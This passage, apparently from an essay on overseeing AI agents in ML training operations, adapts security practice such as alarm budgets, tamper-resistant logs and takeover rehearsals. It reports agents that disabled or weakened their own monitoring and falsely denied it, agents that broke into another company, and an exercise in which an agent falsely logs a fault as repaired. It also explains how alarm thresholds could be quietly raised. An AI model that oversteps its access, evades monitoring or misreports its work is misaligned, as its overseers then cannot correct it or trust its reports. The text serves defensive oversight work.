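The team that trained the Apertus language models has already found one requirement this way, without a formal analysis. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), when training suddenly slowed, engineers often had to collect new data and combine separate datasets before they could rule out causes. A display designed for that decision would list the possible causes and show the evidence for and against each.

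The method suits model quality less well, because colleagues may disagree about what they want from a model. Some data scientists in Leest's focus groups considered a model correct if its predictions matched how often something really happens, while business staff wanted it to trigger the number of actions they expected. An interviewer would have to write two lists of requirements or get the two groups to agree first. The method's benefit is also unproven. *The awareness of operators* lists what SOC operators need to know, but nobody seems to have tested a display based on the list.

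Recording recent changes takes less work, and ML teams mostly meet the conditions for it, since they change their systems constantly and usually have the information already. One of Leest's participants said that his team tracked every version but that nobody automatically matched the versions with the alerts. A timeline could connect the two by showing code releases, new data, changed settings and replaced machines next to the loss curve.

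The timeline should also include what the agents do, because each restart changes the system. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes Aegis, a program that repairs well-known training failures by itself, reports each action to the people handling the incident, and passes new kinds of failure to a person.

A change record is less useful when nothing has changed or when the symptom appears late. The team that built Aegis traced some sudden jumps in the loss to a single faulty GPU, which no list of changes would have included. One of Leest's teams noticed only after a few months that a filter was removing a quarter of its data. A team that makes five changes a day would have made about 450 more after three months. Engineers would find the filter sooner by searching for changes that affect the amount of data than by working backward from the most recent change.

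### A budget for false alarms

When real problems are rare, even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts. This applies to any alarm, so machine-learning teams can adopt the security practice almost unchanged, starting with how many alerts their engineers can investigate. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) found that engineers often set alerts on every input and prediction of a model, then investigated only a fraction of the alerts.

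Suppose a team checks 2,000 such measurements every hour, and each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. That makes 48 false alarms a day. If the on-call engineer has time for six alerts a day, the false-alarm rate has to fall below 0.0125 percent to leave her time for real ones.

One of Leest's teams reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together. If two independent signals each have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, both will give a false alarm together only 0.01 percent of the time. But if each independently catches 90 percent of faults, requiring both signals catches only 81 percent. Signals are also often related. A public holiday can change a model's inputs and its predictions at once, so the real false-alarm rate will be higher than 0.01 percent.

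A false alarm in a SOC mostly takes up an analyst's time, but in training it can also stop the job. ByteRobust, as Wan and colleagues describe it, removes a machine immediately only when the evidence clearly points to it. When a crash or an invalid loss has no clear cause, it pauses the job to run tests. If the tests take 15 minutes, one false alarm a day uses about 1 percent of the cluster's time. A team therefore needs to set separate limits on the engineers' hours and GPU-hours that false alarms take up.

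The calculation doesn't work for model quality, because a team that never learns which alarms were right can't count the false ones. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't guarantee that a team will respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

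### Who must know what?

Endsley defines team situation awareness as each member knowing what they need to know for their own job. This definition fits ML infrastructure because specialists divide the work. When the training loss jumps, a hardware engineer may know that a machine came back from repair yesterday, a data engineer may know that the job has just reached a new batch of text, and a researcher may know that someone changed a setting. The on-call engineer can't keep track of all this, but she can know which specialist to ask.

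Most gaps seem to occur between teams. In Leest's focus groups, ML engineers repeatedly traced problems to data, tables or settings that another team managed. One team spent two weeks on a fault that began with a configuration change where the data entered the system. Naveed and colleagues found unclear responsibilities and missing skills reported in 30 of their sources. The only problem reported more often, in 31 sources, was the difficulty of locating a fault among connected components.

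A list of owners helps but is probably not enough. In Rajivan and Cooke's experiment, the members of each team had all the clues between them, but they mostly discussed what several of them already knew. The incident lead should therefore ask each owner for something the others may not have heard. The bias toward shared information may be weaker among engineers who know each other's jobs.

The list should also include people outside engineering. One participant told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", meaning that staff reported any odd output they saw. This works only if staff know whom to tell and the on-call engineer takes their reports seriously.

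### Rehearsing takeover

Rehearsal is worthwhile if people sometimes have to take over, have enough time to do so and can practice on something realistic. People do sometimes have to take over difficult work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people at OpenAI had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those were research tasks, and engineers probably intervene much less often in routine restarts, so they get less practice with them.

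The second condition holds better here than in aviation. A paused training job wastes money, but an engineer can usually stop the agent and spend 20 minutes reading the logs. She has less time if customers are waiting for the model's answers. The third condition is easy to meet, because a team can replay an old failure or plant a fault in a small job.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They recommend building in pauses for thought, teaching people to recognize fatigue and rotating oversight duty. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Rehearsals should therefore sometimes include an agent whose report is wrong.

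One rehearsal won't be enough, because operators have to keep updating their mental models after their initial training, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes. It makes sense to rehearse again when the agent gets a new model or new permissions. The evidence that automation makes takeover harder comes mostly from laboratory tasks, and whether rehearsal helps in an ML cluster is untested. A team should therefore record how long takeovers take before and after it starts rehearsing.

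### A worked exercise

This exercise is for an on-call engineer whose agents restart failed training jobs. Her goal is to keep the job making progress without damaging the model. She has two decisions to make:

1. Should the agent go on restarting the job, or should I stop it and take over?
2. Which checkpoint should the job continue from?

The organizers prepare a simulated job with 16 machines and four spares. It saves a checkpoint on the hour and at half past. At 1:40 a.m., they make machine 11 start returning slightly wrong results. The loss becomes invalid and the job fails at 2:10, 2:40 and 3:10. Each time, the agent replaces the machine that reported the error first, which is never machine 11, and restarts the job from the latest checkpoint. It then writes in the incident log that it has repaired the fault. At 3:20 the simulation stops, the screens go blank, and the engineer answers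 six freeze probes.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many times has the agent restarted the job tonight? | Three | 1 |
| Perception | When did the job save its latest checkpoint? | 3:00 | 2 |
| Comprehension | What is causing the failures? | Machine 11 | 1 |
| Comprehension | Which is the latest checkpoint you would trust? | 1:30 | 2 |
| Projection | If nobody steps in, when will the job fail with no spare machine left? | 4:10 | 1 |
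| Projection | If nobody steps in, which checkpoint will the agent load next? | 3:30 | 2 |

The organizers know the answers because they planted the fault and have already run the simulation to the end. The projection questions resemble those in *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising automated drones. For one question, participants estimated how many drones were likely to stop the automation within a minute if operations continued unchanged.

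The telemetry has to contain the evidence for every answer. For example, a graph should show machine 11's results drifting from the others' after 1:40. The questions shouldn't mention a faulty machine, because that would give away the cause.

An engineer who reads only the agent's log could answer four of the six questions correctly and miss both comprehension questions. Her score of 67 percent would look respectable, but she would trust a damaged checkpoint and probably let the agent continue. In other runs, the agent should repair the fault correctly so that engineers don't learn to take over every time.

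### How many answers does a trial need?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new display raises the share of correct answers from 60 to 75 percent, and gives each display to a different group of engineers. The number of independent answers it needs per display is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Here *p₁* is 0.60, *p₂* is 0.75 and *p̄* is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. So

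*n* = [1.96 × 0.662 + 0.84 × 0.654]² / 0.15² ≈ 152.

If four engineers each answer six questions in two scenarios, they give 48 answers per display. With so few answers, the company has only about a 35 percent chance of detecting the improvement. It could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, from 60 to about 85 percent.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If any two answers from the same engineer have a correlation of 0.1, her 12 answers carry as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.1), or 5.7, independent ones. The four engineers' 48 answers then count as about 23, and the company needs 27 engineers per display instead of 13. It needs even more to compare the displays separately on perception, comprehension and projection, since only four of each engineer's 12 answers belong to each level. Having every engineer use both displays,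 in different scenarios, would reduce the number of engineers needed.

Few companies have that many engineers on call for one cluster, but several could run the same exercise and combine their results. Trials of this size are possible, since the nuclear industry has run one. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) used freeze probes at two pauses with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators.

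A team of four can still use the exercise to look for problems. If all four miss the same question, someone should check whether the display hides the answer, though the shared miss may also be chance. If each engineer has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, there is about a 27 percent chance that all four will miss the same question at least once in 12 questions.

### When nobody knows the right answer

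Planted faults work well for machines and checkpoints, but less well for the quality of a model in use, where there may be no agreed ground truth. Acting on a model's predictions can also remove the evidence needed to check them. If a bank blocks a payment because a model predicts fraud, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

One of Leest's teams gets around this by making predictions for a small part of its traffic without acting on them, then waiting to see what happens. Regulations or the risk of losses prevented other teams from doing the same. Many teams use substitutes instead, such as changes in users' behavior, but Naveed and colleagues list their reliability as an open problem. Neither approach helps much with judging a chatbot's essay, because two competent readers may disagree about whether it is good.

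Researchers can still test engineers on facts that have definite answers, such as which servers run the new version of a model, what share of requests those servers handle and which tests the new version has passed. An engineer who answers all of these questions correctly may still be wrong about whether the model has got worse, so her score measures only part of her awareness.

Faults that appear late cause a different problem. A freeze-probe exercise lasts perhaps half an hour, and the outages that researchers have studied in detail mostly lasted a few hours, but an ML fault may take weeks to appear. The on-call shifts that Shankar and Garcia describe typically last one or two weeks, so the engineer who sees the effects of a change may not be the one who was on call when it was made.

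It would also help if engineers wrote a short prediction with each change, like those responders can post before a repair. For the data filter, it might have been "this should remove less than 1 percent of the examples". Anyone could have checked that the same day, months before the team noticed that a quarter of the examples were missing. For effects that take longer to appear, the prediction should include a date and the name of the person who will check it.

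### When an agent controls the monitoring

SOC and SRE practices assume that people can find some source of information that the system they are watching doesn't control. AI agents weaken this assumption because they may write the incident reports people use to judge them, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that such reports can conceal failures. Agents can also change the monitoring itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI agents that weakened safeguards in October took routine coding instructions as permission, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

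Such an agent has something in common with both a broken tool and an intruder.

| | Tool that fails | Intruder who hides | Agent that changes its monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why information is missing | Something broke. | The intruder deleted or altered it. | The agent removed or weakened an alarm, perhaps as a side effect of its task. |
| How it got access | It needed none. | By theft or through a flaw | The company granted it. |
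| What people see | Often a gap in the data | As little as the intruder can manage | Possibly a quiet dashboard and a report that all is well |
| SOC habits that help most | Check that every source is still reporting. | Keep copies of logs out of reach, and compare independent sources. | Do all of these, restrict who can change alarms, and test the alarms. |

When a log collector fails, the team loses important and trivial entries alike, and a check for machines that have stopped reporting will usually reveal the gap. The same check will catch an agent that switches off an alarm completely, but not one that raises the alarm's threshold until it never goes off, because the alarm will still report that it is working.

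An intruder can choose what to delete, so a SOC promptly copies its logs to a system that the intruder's stolen account can't change. This practice transfers well to agents, since an agent that can repair a cluster shouldn't be able to edit the record of what it has done. Looking for unauthorized access helps less, because the agent is authorized and its changes look like ordinary maintenance. Intruders who use legitimate administrative tools are similarly hard to detect, but a SOC can shut them out once it recognizes them. A team that wants its agents to keep working has to limit what they are allowed to change instead.

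The agent may also be easier to catch than an intruder. If it removed an alarm because it misread an instruction, it may not have tried to hide the change, which will be in the version history. Either way, its own account is poor evidence. An engineer who asks it whether the alarms still work should also check the settings herself, or have a colleague plant a harmless fault that ought to trigger them. Planting a fault is the most useful of these habits because it exposes a broken alarm whether a failure, an intruder or an agent caused it. The agent shouldn't know about the test in advance. A person should also approve any change to the alarms, though that helps only if they read the change first.

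These recommendations are based on differences between the three cases, because researchers haven't yet measured how well SOC habits work against agents. Any test of the engineers' awareness should take its correct answers from planted faults or from logs that the agent can't edit. If the answers come from the agent's reports, an engineer who repeats the agent's mistake will score full marks, and one who has found the real fault will lose points.

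The team can estimate how far to trust the agent's reports by checking a random sample of them against those logs. If 5 percent of the reports are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one wrong report, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. Checking 60 reports may take an engineer several days, but she will also be practicing the diagnosis that the agent normally does.
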